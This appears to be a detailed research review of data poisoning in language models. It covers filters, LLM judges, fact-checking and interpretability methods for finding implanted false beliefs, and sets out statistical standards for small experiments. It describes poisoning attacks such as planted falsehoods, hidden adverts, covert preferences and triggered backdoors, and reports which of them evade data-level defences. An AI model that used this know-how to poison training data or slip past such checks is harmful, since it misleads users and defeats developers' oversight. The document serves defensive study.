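Deduplication doesn't remove false claims that are worded differently each time, and a language model can easily write each false article separately, as in the vaccine attack. It also removes true copies as readily as false ones. If a true report appears on 50 news sites in the same words and a false one appears in 50 different wordings, deduplication leaves one true text and 50 false ones.

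Crude corruption can escape this filter too. A reversed article shares almost no runs of text with the original, and random misspellings break up many of the matches between copies. A program that searches for duplicates can therefore miss text that a quality classifier would reject at once.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also read each training example and flag any that look suspicious. Chaudhari and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model score question-and-answer pairs for bias from 1 to 10. The answers with hidden adverts got low scores, distributed just like those of clean answers from other tasks. Older detectors for toxic or prejudiced language did no better. For example, a toxicity detector gave both the biased and the clean versions a score of zero.

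In the most detailed test of such defences, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, in *Insider Training*, tried to make a 12-billion-parameter model fond of either turkeys or the United Kingdom. Some of their poison consisted of prompts that invited the model to praise the target, in a training process that rewarded it for doing so. They compared three filters with random removal:

- A judge, GPT-5-mini, first looked at the whole dataset for suspicious themes and then checked each example against them.
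- A word-frequency filter flagged examples with words that were much more common than in a clean dataset.
- A similarity filter flagged examples that resembled other examples in the suspect dataset more than they resembled clean ones.

The table gives the share of poison that each filter caught, followed by its false positive rate.

| Filter | Prompts about turkeys | Handmade prompts about the UK | Existing prompts about the UK |
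|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Judge model | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Similarity | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

The filters did best on turkeys, probably because a sudden cluster of prompts about a rare topic is conspicuous. The clean data mentioned turkeys in 0.1% of examples and the UK in 2.2%. Easier detection could partly offset the vulnerability of obscure facts that Peng and colleagues found. An attacker may need less text to change a model's answers about an obscure company, but a few hundred new documents about that company would be easier to notice.

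Draganov and colleagues also tried a subtler attack. They told a model to love the target, had it write short answers to ordinary questions, and filtered out any open mention of the target. Every training example was poisoned this way, so there was no clean data to flag by mistake. The three filters caught between 2% and 16% of the examples, and removing those examples made no visible difference to the trained model's preferences.

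A low false positive rate on one dataset may not carry over to another. Draganov and colleagues tuned the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean data, but it flagged 77.6% of a clean collection of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. The similarity filter, tuned to the same target, flagged 13.6%. Both filters measure how unusual a dataset is, and legitimate specialist data is unusual too. This is a serious drawback for small models, which companies often fine-tune on such data.

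Judges also did poorly in other recent tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, meant to make a model leak private training data, into 5,040 clean ones about mathematics. Most settings of three anomaly detectors and a judge model caught none of the poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested a two-stage judge like that of Draganov and colleagues, and a stronger version given a full description of the attack. It found, in the words of its subtitle, that data poisoning "can survive data-level defences".

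The poison in these tests consisted of adverts, hidden preferences, and ordinary-looking examples with a concealed purpose, not false facts. A judge that read one example at a time often had nothing definite to flag. The Marseille sentence is different because a capable judge model can recognise it as false. Scaria and colleagues relied on this kind of ability when they used Gemini to mark their models' answers, and human raters nearly always agreed with its marks. So judges' failure to catch covert poison doesn't show that they would miss plain factual errors.

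Chaudhari and colleagues suggest giving judges narrower rules for each task. For product reviews, a rule could forbid summaries that recommend a different product, and a person could then check the flagged examples. This would catch the adverts in their attack, but only if the developer thought of the rule beforehand.

A developer can have a model rewrite suspicious text instead of discarding it. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 paraphrased examples that the researchers had tampered with. Before the tampering, LLaMA2-7B classified about 72% of test items correctly. Appended tokens reduced this to about 15%, and paraphrasing restored it to 65%. Paraphrasing also raised accuracy from 22% to 50% for changed characters and from 16% to 40% for swapped words. Rewriting therefore helped most against the crudest tampering. Faithfully paraphrasing a false statement would leave it false and probably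 make it better written.

### Checking claims against trusted sources

A filter that measures fluency will, almost by definition, find gibberish more easily than fluent misinformation. A fact-checker can catch fluent misinformation by extracting the claims from a text, looking each one up in sources that the developer trusts, and flagging the text if they contradict it. Any encyclopedia would contradict the claim about Marseille. But the fact-checker would miss crude corruption. It would find no readable claim in "siraP si ecnarF fo latipac ehT", and it would rightly find nothing false in "The kapital of Frans is Paris". Running a fluency filter first, which takes little compute, and then a fact-checker would cover both kinds of poison.

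Consistency in false claims also helps fact-checkers. If an attacker has written 2,000 articles around one false claim, a developer who refutes it once can then search for the other articles that repeat it. Random errors would each need a separate refutation. Attackers can make the search harder, though. Wallace and colleagues wrote poisoned text that never contained the phrase whose meaning it was supposed to change, so searching for that phrase would not have found it.

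Any check against reference works would miss some falsehoods. No reference work covers how many hot dogs technology reporters can eat, and the same gap exists for recent events, small companies and private individuals. Experts may dispute medical and political claims. The checker must also distinguish a page that makes a false claim from a novel or a page that quotes the claim to debunk it. An advert or a one-sided selection of true statements may contain nothing false.

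False alarms also add up faster than in the earlier example, because a page contains many claims. If a checker wrongly rejects a share $f$ of true claims and a page has $n$ of them, the chance that it flags a clean page is

$$1 - (1-f)^n,$$

assuming that its errors are independent. With 20 claims per page and an error rate of only 1%, it would flag 18% of clean pages. In a corpus of a million documents, that is about 180,000. To flag only 1% of clean pages, it would have to be wrong about no more than one true claim in 2,000. Removing single sentences instead of whole pages would waste less text.

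The computing cost depends mainly on the size of the checker. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and reading a token takes about two. If a judge with $M$ parameters reads the whole corpus once before a model with $N$ parameters trains on it once, the cost relative to training is

$$\frac{2M}{6N} = \frac{M}{3N}.$$

Just reading the text with a 30-billion-parameter judge would take about 3.3 times as much compute as training a 3-billion-parameter model on it. If the judge also had to read 500 tokens of reference material for each of 20 claims on a 500-token page, it would process 21 times as much text, and the check would take about 70 times as much compute as the training. Thorough checking looks demanding by comparison because small models take little compute to train. A large developer could spread the compute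 for checking over every model that uses the corpus.

Developers can reduce the work of checking by covering only the subjects where errors do the most harm. In the vaccine researchers' corpus, checking only the 60 medical topics in their original design would cut the work by more than 95%, but would leave the other subjects unprotected.

Fine-tuning data takes much less work to check. Scaria and colleagues' clean set had 11,265 examples, which a large model could check in a short time. At two minutes per example, a person could check them in about 375 hours, or roughly ten weeks of full-time work. A company that fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand medical or legal answers has little excuse for not checking them. But it usually can't check the pre-training data of the model it started from, and may not know what that data was.

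Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note about attacks on much more powerful systems, proposes that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything they train on. It gives no measurements for this proposal, but such a record would also help with ordinary falsehoods. To filter out poisoned text, developers have to guess which claims an attacker might have planted. With a complete record, a developer who later found the trained model naming Marseille as the capital of France could search for the documents that caused the error.

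## Finding false beliefs in a trained model

Somebody has to notice that an answer is false before a developer can trace it to the documents that caused it. Crude corruption is easy to notice because almost any question will reveal that a model writes backwards or in broken sentences. Fluent misinformation leaves the model's prose normal and changes only particular answers, so a tester has to ask about an affected subject to find it.

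If a share $q$ of all possible questions gets a damaged answer, a tester who asks $n$ random questions sees at least one damaged answer with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If half of a model's replies are garbled, a tester who asks five questions has a 97% chance of seeing at least one garbled reply. If an attacker has changed 10 facts out of 100,000, a tester who asks a thousand questions has a less than 10% chance of asking about any of them. Even a tester who does could overlook the planted answer among ordinary mistakes. The small instruction-tuned models that Scaria and colleagues used got about a fifth of the test questions wrong before anyone corrupted their training data. At that rate, a thousand questions would produce about 190 wrong answers, of which perhaps one would be planted.

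A trigger can hide even crude damage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the poisoned models wrote gibberish only when the prompt contained the trigger.

### Why general benchmarks miss planted facts

Developers usually check a new model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that produce a single score. Alber and colleagues found in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* that models trained on poisoned data matched clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks but wrote more harmful text.

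The size of the tests explains part of this. MedQA, one of the benchmarks that Alber and colleagues used, has 1,273 English test questions from medical licensing exams. If a model gets about half of them right, its score has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. An attack that turned ten correct answers about vaccines into wrong ones would lower the score by only 0.8 points. Exam questions also offer fixed options, whereas the poisoned models produced harmful text when answering freely. Models this small, with so little training, also probably scored not far above chance on licensing questions, so poisoning could not have lowered their scores much.

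Guessing may also explain one of the results that Churina and colleagues describe as stable. On HH-RLHF, a collection of paired replies in which people marked the one they preferred, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.487 before poisoning and averaged 0.482–0.486 afterwards. If the score is the share of pairs in which the model favours the preferred reply, it was close to chance both times. Scores also hardly changed on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions and not about the 52 test facts. The same model scored 0.242 before training and averaged 0.239 during training on false passages alone, although by the end of that training it gave the planted falsehood in answer to more than half of the questions about the test facts.

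On a test of formal logic, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.472 to averages of 0.73–0.81 after poisoning. Churina and colleagues suggest that poisoning made meaning interfere less with logic. But the 3-billion-parameter model's score fell, from 0.860 to about 0.80. Since the two sizes scored about the same after poisoning, something about the test may have held down the larger model's original score. Only scores on HellaSwag, the commonsense test, fell sharply at both sizes, and training the smaller model on true passages lowered its score about as much.

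A security scan was also hard to interpret. Churina and colleagues ran Garak, an open-source program that probes language models for weaknesses, and report that poisoning made the models more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in the prompt overrides the model's instructions. But in their detailed results, the 3-billion-parameter model's pass rate on this test rose from 0.35 to 0.96, which taken literally means that poisoning made it safer. That may be true, because a model that answers every prompt with chat about hockey won't follow injected instructions either.

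Larger models show the same gap between benchmark scores and answers to targeted questions. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on hospital notes paired with advice against the COVID-19 vaccine. It then recommended the vaccine for 20% of test patients, compared with 99.5% after fine-tuning on clean answers. On three medical benchmarks, the poisoned copy scored 2.0 to 3.7 points below the clean one. The largest of these differences is too big to be chance, but a developer would need a clean copy to detect it. Copies fine-tuned to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than their clean counterparts.

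Benchmarks can miss a false belief regardless of how it entered the model. In 2024, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* described inserting false biomedical facts by directly changing 1.1% of a model's parameters, without poisoned data. The model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

### Scoring a true answer against a false one

A targeted test measures a model's preference for the true answer to a question about one fact. The measure is the log-likelihood difference, $\Delta LL$, which is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. For example, Churina and colleagues used a question about the atomic number of gold, with 79 as the true answer and 78 as the false one. Suppose a model gives 79 a probability of 0.70 and 78 a probability of 0.05, so that $\Delta LL = \log 14 \approx 2.6$. After an update on new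 text, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, and $\Delta LL$ is about 0.3. The model still answers 79, so checking only its answers would miss the change. But the odds in favor of 79 have dropped from 14:1 to 4:3, which is a good reason to look at the new text.

The tester has to choose the false answer as well as the question. Suppose the poison instead gives gold's atomic number as 197, which is roughly its atomic weight. The model might then give 197 a probability of 0.60, 79 a probability of 0.20 and 78 a probability of 0.03. The log-probability difference between 79 and 78 would be 1.9, which looks fine, even though the model answers 197. An open question would catch this error, so it makes sense to use both kinds of test.

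Above all, the tester must know which facts to ask about. Churina and colleagues knew because they had planted the falsehoods themselves. Scoring thousands of pairs on a small model takes little computation, so most of the work is writing the list of facts to test. A hospital would surely include drug doses, but few testers would think to include the year a minor chipmaker was founded.

A developer who still has the previous version of the model can search more broadly by asking both versions a large set of questions and reading only the answers that changed. This doesn't require an answer key. Some of the changes will reflect real news or corrections, and somebody has to sort these from the falsehoods.

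Another idea is to ask the same question in different words and check whether the answers agree. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the prompts, the success rate of the fine-tuning attacks fell by an average of 43% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama 3.3 70B. If the attacker had also trained on reworded prompts, the drop shrank to 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama.

This test has a more basic problem with small models, because clean ones are inconsistent too. Before any poisoning, one of Churina and colleagues' models correctly named the rubber object that hockey players hit as a puck. But when asked whether a puck was that object, it answered "no", and when asked to choose between a puck, a ball, a disc and a shuttlecock, it answered with a hockey stick, which wasn't one of the options.

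### Reading the answer layer by layer

With access to the parameters, a tester can also watch an answer form inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. After each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. After the last layer, an output step converts the final token's activation into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A technique known as the logit lens applies this output step early:

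1. Run a question through the model and save the activation of the prompt's last token after every layer.
2. Apply the output step to each saved activation, as if that layer were the last.
3. At each layer, subtract the logit of the false answer's first token from that of the true answer's.

A positive result means this layer's activation favours the true answer. Logit differences are differences in log-probability, so a value of 2.3 means the true answer's first token is ten times as likely as the false answer's.

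Churina and colleagues averaged these readings over their 52 questions. After training on false passages alone, the average was slightly below zero in the middle layers and fell to −7.3 at the last layer. When half of the passages were false, it stayed near zero until the final layers and ended at −1.5. At a poison rate of 10%, it ended between +3 and +4. Individual questions varied a lot. The preference for "cheetah" over "tiger" as the fastest animal lasted until about layer 26 and then fell to −11.5, while the preference for "zebra" over "okapi" reversed as early as layer 9.

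Churina and colleagues conclude that a poisoned model still retrieves the correct fact but then loses it in the last layers. Their readings support this only weakly, because true answers also emerge late. At a poison rate of 10%, the strong positive values appear in the final layers too. Any answer, true or false, may simply become readable through the lens in those layers.

They also cite a reading of about +18 in favour of "cheetah" before the first layer as evidence that early knowledge is intact. At that point, the activation reflects only the prompt's last token, which may be a punctuation mark, so it can't contain knowledge about animals.

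The lens's reading at the last layer only repeats the model's answer, and its earlier readings require the same pair of true and false answers as the simpler test. The lens is therefore more useful for studying a known false belief than for finding a new one.

### Replacing poisoned activations with clean ones

Activation patching tests whether changing an activation changes the answer. The tester runs the same question through a clean copy of the model and the poisoned one. The tester then replaces the poisoned model's activation for the prompt's last token at a chosen layer with the clean model's, and runs the remaining layers as usual. If $\Delta LL$ was negative before the swap and is zero or positive after it, the patch has restored the true belief.

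Patching restored up to 56.8% of the beliefs that poisoning had flipped. It worked best in the last layers of each model, 19–24 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 29–36 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Patching three neighbouring layers at once was no better than patching the best single layer. The more strongly a model preferred the false answer, the less patching helped, with a correlation of −0.58 in the smaller model and −0.74 in the larger.

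The success of late patches is weak evidence of where the false belief is stored. Only the output step follows the last layer, so a patch there passes on the clean model's answer almost unchanged. It is more surprising that these patches failed to correct so many beliefs. The clean model may itself have answered some questions wrongly, or the training may have altered the output step.

Patching also requires a clean copy of the model. A company that has just updated its own model will have one, but a company that downloaded a poisoned model usually won't. If it did, it could use that copy instead of the poisoned one.

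Churina and colleagues also tried a method that works on the poisoned model alone. They switched off attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens) one at a time and measured how $\Delta LL$ changed. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a few heads in the late layers had most of the influence. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, influential heads appeared as early as layer 1. The tester still has to supply the question and both answers.

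### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A tester might also detect a false belief by other signs, for example if the model recites it but doesn't act on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues tested this with facts they had implanted through synthetic documents, mostly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They asked a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F, instead of 350 °F, to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In such tasks, models mostly acted on their implanted facts, except for the egregious ones. Acting on a false belief spreads the harm, but it also means that a tester could come across the belief without asking about it directly.

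Asking the model to find its own errors worked poorly. Slocum and colleagues told models that somebody had just trained them on something false and asked them to answer from common sense. This only slightly reduced the false answers. When asked what was wrong with a text containing the implanted claim, the models usually spotted only the least plausible claims. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

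Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a 32-billion-parameter model. In one case, 350 °F appeared in the model's reasoning as the usual advice, but its final answer was 450 °F.

Pushing back on a false claim is more useful for working out where it came from, because models give up claims from a prompt more readily than claims from training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports this difference even in models trained to accept whatever facts their prompt supplies. If a chatbot quickly drops a false claim, the claim may have come from a web page it has just read rather than from its training.

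Slocum and colleagues also looked for implanted facts with probes, small classifiers that sort a model's activations into "true" and "false". They trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. It usually classified the implanted false version of a fact as true and the real version as false, so it would have missed most of the implanted beliefs.

A stricter test did find differences. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter model, and also tested 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe caught most of the false facts, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. If the 20 false facts were split evenly among the four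 levels of plausibility, it missed eight in total, all among the most believable.

Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up on words of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, so it may not have detected disbelief. The true facts they implanted were a partial safeguard against this, because those also came from synthetic documents.

The probe also learned from labelled examples of implanted falsehoods, which a developer facing an unknown attack doesn't have. The developer could create some by implanting falsehoods in a spare copy of the model, but an attacker's documents might affect the model differently. The probe tests used only models with at least 8 billion parameters. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts were at least as deeply embedded in larger models as in smaller ones, so a small model's false beliefs may be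 somewhat easier to expose.

### Checking answers against a medical knowledge graph

A tester who doesn't know which facts an attacker changed can check everything the model writes, but another language model may not be a good enough judge. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean medical replies from malicious ones that gave plausible clinical reasons, and reported an accuracy below 1%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-4 probably caught almost none of the malicious replies.

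Alber and colleagues instead checked their models' output against a knowledge graph, a database of statements that each link two concepts, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Their graph held 416,302 statements about 21,706 medical concepts. GPT-4 broke each passage into statements of the same form, and a smaller model matched their terms to the closest ones in the graph. The checker accepted the resulting statement if the graph contained it and rejected it otherwise. It reversed the verdict for negative statements, such as a claim that aspirin does not treat a certain kind of stroke.

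The checker caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its sensitivity, or recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.803 \times 0.919}{0.803 + 0.919} \approx 0.857.$$

The overall accuracy was 78.1%, and together these figures imply a high false positive rate. For every 1,000 passages in the test, about 715 must have been harmful, and the checker flagged 657 of them. It also flagged about 161 of the 285 harmless ones, or 56%. A program that flagged every passage would have an F1 of 83% on this test, slightly below the checker's 85.7%.

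In use, harmful passages would be much rarer. The vaccine model with a poison rate of 0.001% produced harmful text in about 7% of its passages. Out of 1,000 passages from that model, the checker would catch about 64 of the 70 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 520 others, so only one flag in nine would be correct.

Gaps in the graph probably cause many of these false alarms, since the checker treats any true statement missing from the graph as false. When Alber and colleagues tested it on statements taken from the graph and used shuffled versions as the false statements, the F1 score rose to 99.3%. A larger graph and more accurate extraction could therefore improve the checker considerably.

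The checker would do little against crude corruption. GPT-4 was instructed to return nothing if a passage contained no medical relationships, so a page of reversed text might pass with no statements rejected.

### Traces in the model's weights

Poisoned fine-tuning can also leave a trace in the model's parameters, or weights. Yang and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B on data with 0, 50 or 100% poisoned answers. The largest weights added by LoRA tended to be larger when more of the answers were poisoned.

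This measurement needs no list of facts, but Yang and colleagues point out that a tester can't tell whether a model's weights are unusually large without a clean model for comparison. Large weights may also indicate unfamiliar answers more than false ones. Llama already recommended the vaccine to 99.5% of patients before fine-tuning, so the clean answers required little change, while the poisoned ones taught it to give the opposite advice. Reversed text would presumably require large changes too, and accurate specialist data might as well.

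Yang and colleagues also tried to weaken the attack by shrinking the added weights, replacing each weight $x$ with

$$x\,(1-\alpha e^{-x}),$$

where $\alpha$ was between 0.002 and 0.016. The attack that made the model order unnecessary X-rays succeeded 72% of the time instead of 100%, but others weakened less. The formula is meant to shrink large weights more than small ones. For positive weights, it does the opposite, and because LoRA weights are normally close to zero, it shrinks nearly all of them by no more than about 1.6%. It is hard to see how so small a change could stop more than a quarter of the attacks, so the printed formula may not be the one that they used.

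## How to read a small pilot study

Much of the evidence on poisoned small models comes from experiments that test few facts, use one training run per setting, or have no clean-trained model for comparison. A pilot study on one or two weak models can have all three problems, and readers can estimate their effect with simple arithmetic.

### Weak models have less to lose

In Scaria and colleagues' tests, the smallest Gemma 3 model answered 42% of questions correctly before any corruption, and the largest answered 94%. If corruption lowered these scores to 32% and 79%, the larger model would lose more points (15 against 10), but the smaller one would lose a greater share of its correct answers (24% against 16%). Which model looks more vulnerable therefore depends on the measure.

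Scaria and colleagues describe a "capability curse", in which better models learn false answers more readily. Part of their evidence is that the best models, such as Phi-4 Mini, lost the most accuracy. But Phi-4 Mini started at 97%, and a model that starts at 42% can't lose more than 42 points. Their other evidence, that larger models followed the counterfactual pattern more closely, doesn't have this problem.

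It is better to score only the questions that the model answered correctly before the poisoning:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{answers right before and wrong after}}{\text{answers right before}}$$

*Are You Sure?* (2023), which tests whether chatbots change their answers when challenged, uses a measure of this kind. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) instead divides by all questions, which brings back the baseline problem. Suppose the weaker model above loses 14 right answers out of 100 questions and gains 4 new ones, while the stronger one loses 16 and gains 1. The losses are 14% and 16% of all questions, but 33% and 17% of the answers that were right before.

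Even the flip rate can mislead if many right answers were lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows 23 of 100 answers on a four-option test and guesses the other 77, getting about 19 of them right, for a score of 42. If further training only reshuffles the guesses, about 14 of the lucky answers become wrong and about as many wrong ones become right. The score stays at about 42, but 14 of the 42 originally right answers have flipped, a rate of 33% without any poison. An experimenter can reduce this effect by counting only facts that the model gets right in several wordings, and can estimate what remains from the flip rate of a model trained on clean data.

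The experimenter also has to decide in advance how to count answers that are neither right nor the planted falsehood. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares how a 1.5-billion-parameter model responds to emotional and to simple pushback. The odds ratio was 0.41 when only switches to a wrong answer counted, and 1.47 when abandoned answers counted too, although the second result was not statistically significant. This choice matters even more when comparing poison that makes answers unreadable with poison that makes them false.

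### What 52 questions can show

If a share $p$ of $n$ independent answers flip, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Churina and colleagues used 52 facts. With that many questions and a flip rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 12 points either way if the model answered every question correctly at first. If it answered only 42% of them correctly, 22 questions remain and the margin grows to 19 points.

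This formula fails for small samples and extreme results. If none of the 52 answers flip, it gives a margin of zero, as though the experiment had proved that flips never happen. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, which here allows a true flip rate of up to 7%.

Comparing two kinds of poison takes more questions than measuring one. To tell flip rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each arm of the experiment (each group of identically treated models) needs about

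$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30% and 40%, the answer is 356 independent questions per arm. With 52 per arm, an experimenter could reliably detect only a difference of about 26 points.

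Testing both arms on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because some facts are easier to overturn than others, whichever poison is used. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, the same few questions were repeatedly among the most and least reliable across model sizes and poison rates. Suppose that out of every 100 questions, 23 flip in both arms, 17 only in the first and 7 only in the second. The rates are again 40% and 30%, but McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that flip in one arm and not the other, needs about 186 shared questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free program that runs this test and calculates sample sizes.

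### Rewordings are not new facts

Churina and colleagues had 212 facts but used 52 in their training runs to save computing time. They asked about each in ten formats, which gives 520 answers. These are less informative than 520 independent answers would be, because a model that has learned that the capital of France is Marseille will tend to say so in most of the ten formats.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by the design effect,

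$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of wordings per fact and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to two wordings of the same fact. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a $\rho$ of about 0.74 for variants of the same maths problem. If rewordings of a fact behave similarly, the design effect for ten wordings is 7.7, and the 520 answers carry as much information as 68 independent ones. At a flip rate of 30%, the margin is then 11 points instead of the 4 that a naive calculation gives. Even with unlimited rewordings, 52 facts would never be worth more than about 70 independent answers.

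Qiu also measured the loss of precision directly. From one draw to the next, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of 10 templates. Rewordings still help to show whether a false belief depends on the phrasing of the question, but the experimenter should average them into one score per fact. Kaplan calculates the margins in a similar way, by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

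### One training run is one sample

Asking a model more questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Each run starts from a random seed, which sets the order of the data and some of the starting values. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had been trying to explain.

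Their standard deviation was 4.4 points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 on its least stable task, or a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With noise of this size, detecting a 10-point difference between two arms takes three or four runs per arm, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 12.

Noise isn't always this large. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model on three different sets of data, and the model's average score over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. Poisoning experiments usually test one narrow behaviour, and those results vary more than a broad average. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found that the number of seeds needed could more than double between two versions of the same experiment,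 so experimenters should measure the noise in their own setting.

Scaria and colleagues did not repeat their runs. This matters less for their averages over 12 or more models than for single surprising results, such as one Llama model's 47% accuracy after character reversal.

A small experiment can still be convincing if the effect is large. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) altered grammatical patterns in the training data of a 124-million-parameter model. Across five seeds, the main change in the model's preferences was 0.73 (standard deviation 0.07), compared with 0.03 in the control arm.

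### Controls

Each arm should contain the same number of poisoned tokens, and the experimenter should report both the poison rate and the poison count. The rate alone can be misleading. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), when Gemma 3 4B was trained only on poisoned data, a poison rate of 100%, it learned a backdoor only with about 50,000 examples or more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, lowering the rate at a fixed dataset size also lowered the count, so those runs alone couldn't separate the effects of the two.

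Equal numbers of passages don't guarantee equal doses, because misspelling a word or reversing its letters often splits it into more tokens. If corruption lengthens each passage from 60 tokens to 90, 50 passages contain 4,500 poisoned tokens instead of 3,000. An experimenter who matches token counts will have fewer repetitions of each claim in the crude arm, and should check whether matching passage counts instead changes the result.

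Every arm should target the same facts. If one arm targets capitals and another targets minor chipmakers, the difference in their results may come from how well the model had learned each set of facts.

A pilot study should include a clean arm, a group of models trained on unaltered text for as long as the others, because further training alone can change a model. In Kaplan's experiment, fine-tuning on *correct* medical advice reduced a model's refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 79%, though that change was within the noise of a 35-question test. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) compares models trained on gibberish with clean models that have the same design, number of training tokens and schedule.

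**One difference at a time.** Grammar, plausibility and coherence each need a separate arm. Krestnikov's experiments are a good model for the coherence arm.

### When a detection claim counts

A claim that poison is hard to detect needs a detection rate and a false positive rate. A report that nobody noticed the poison provides neither. Perhaps nobody looked, or the readers were checking for something else. Even if 20 people read a poisoned passage carefully and none objects, the 95% Wilson interval for the true detection rate extends to 16%.

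*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) calls its poisoned examples "indistinguishable" from harmless ones because they contain no trigger. The claim rests on that reasoning rather than on a measurement. In some settings, the poisoned poems and stories contain a planted word such as "Guatemala" five times in capital letters, which an attentive reader might well notice.

The experimenter should fix each detector and its threshold before seeing the poisoned data. Someone who tries ten thresholds and reports the best has fitted the detector to that data. The clean sample also has to be large enough to support the stated false positive rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,800 clean passages with no false alarms.

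Sometimes the experimenter can calculate the false positive rate. Bouaziz and colleagues chose the tokens of their secret response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136, so they can calculate how often a model that never saw their data would match the response by chance.

Human and model judges should not know which arm a text came from. They should see clean and altered passages in random order, without being told how many are altered. When Scaria and colleagues had Gemini check whether an answer followed a corruption pattern, they told it which pattern to look for. Their human raters used the same criteria, so the high agreement between Gemini and the raters doesn't rule out a shared bias.

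### An affordable experiment

An experimenter with one graphics processor could compare the effects of crude and fluent poison on a model of about 1 billion parameters. OLMo 2 1B would be a reasonable choice, since it answered 83% of Scaria and colleagues' questions correctly before corruption.

The experimenter would screen about 1,000 simple facts and keep 400 that the model answers correctly in at least four of five wordings. Each fact needs 100 short passages of about 60 tokens, in which only the answer itself gives the answer away. A program would then alter copies of these passages to create the arms:

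| Arm | Altered passages | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Effect of further training |
| Consistent falsehood | The capital of France is Marseille | Fluent misinformation, the reference for the other false arms |
| Scattered falsehoods | Marseille in one passage, Lyon or Lille in others | Coherence |
| Implausible falsehood | The capital of France is Lima | Plausibility |
| Reversed falsehood | Marseille is France of capital The | Grammar |
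| Reversed truth | Paris is France of capital The | Crude corruption without a false claim |

Reversing whole words leaves the number of tokens almost unchanged, so the doses stay nearly equal. Two doses would be enough to start with: 10% and 50% of the passages about each fact, with the rest left true. If training covers these passages five times and adds 8 million tokens of ordinary text, each run has 20 million tokens, of which 6% or 30% are poisoned. A trial run on other facts should first confirm that the higher dose changes some answers.

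Five seeds for each combination of poisoned arm and dose, plus 20 for the clean arm, make 70 runs. At six operations per parameter per token, each run takes about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or 40 minutes on a processor that performs 50 trillion a second. All 70 would take about two days on that processor. Someone with less computing power could start from *PolyPythias* (2025), a public collection of models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each size trained with several seeds.

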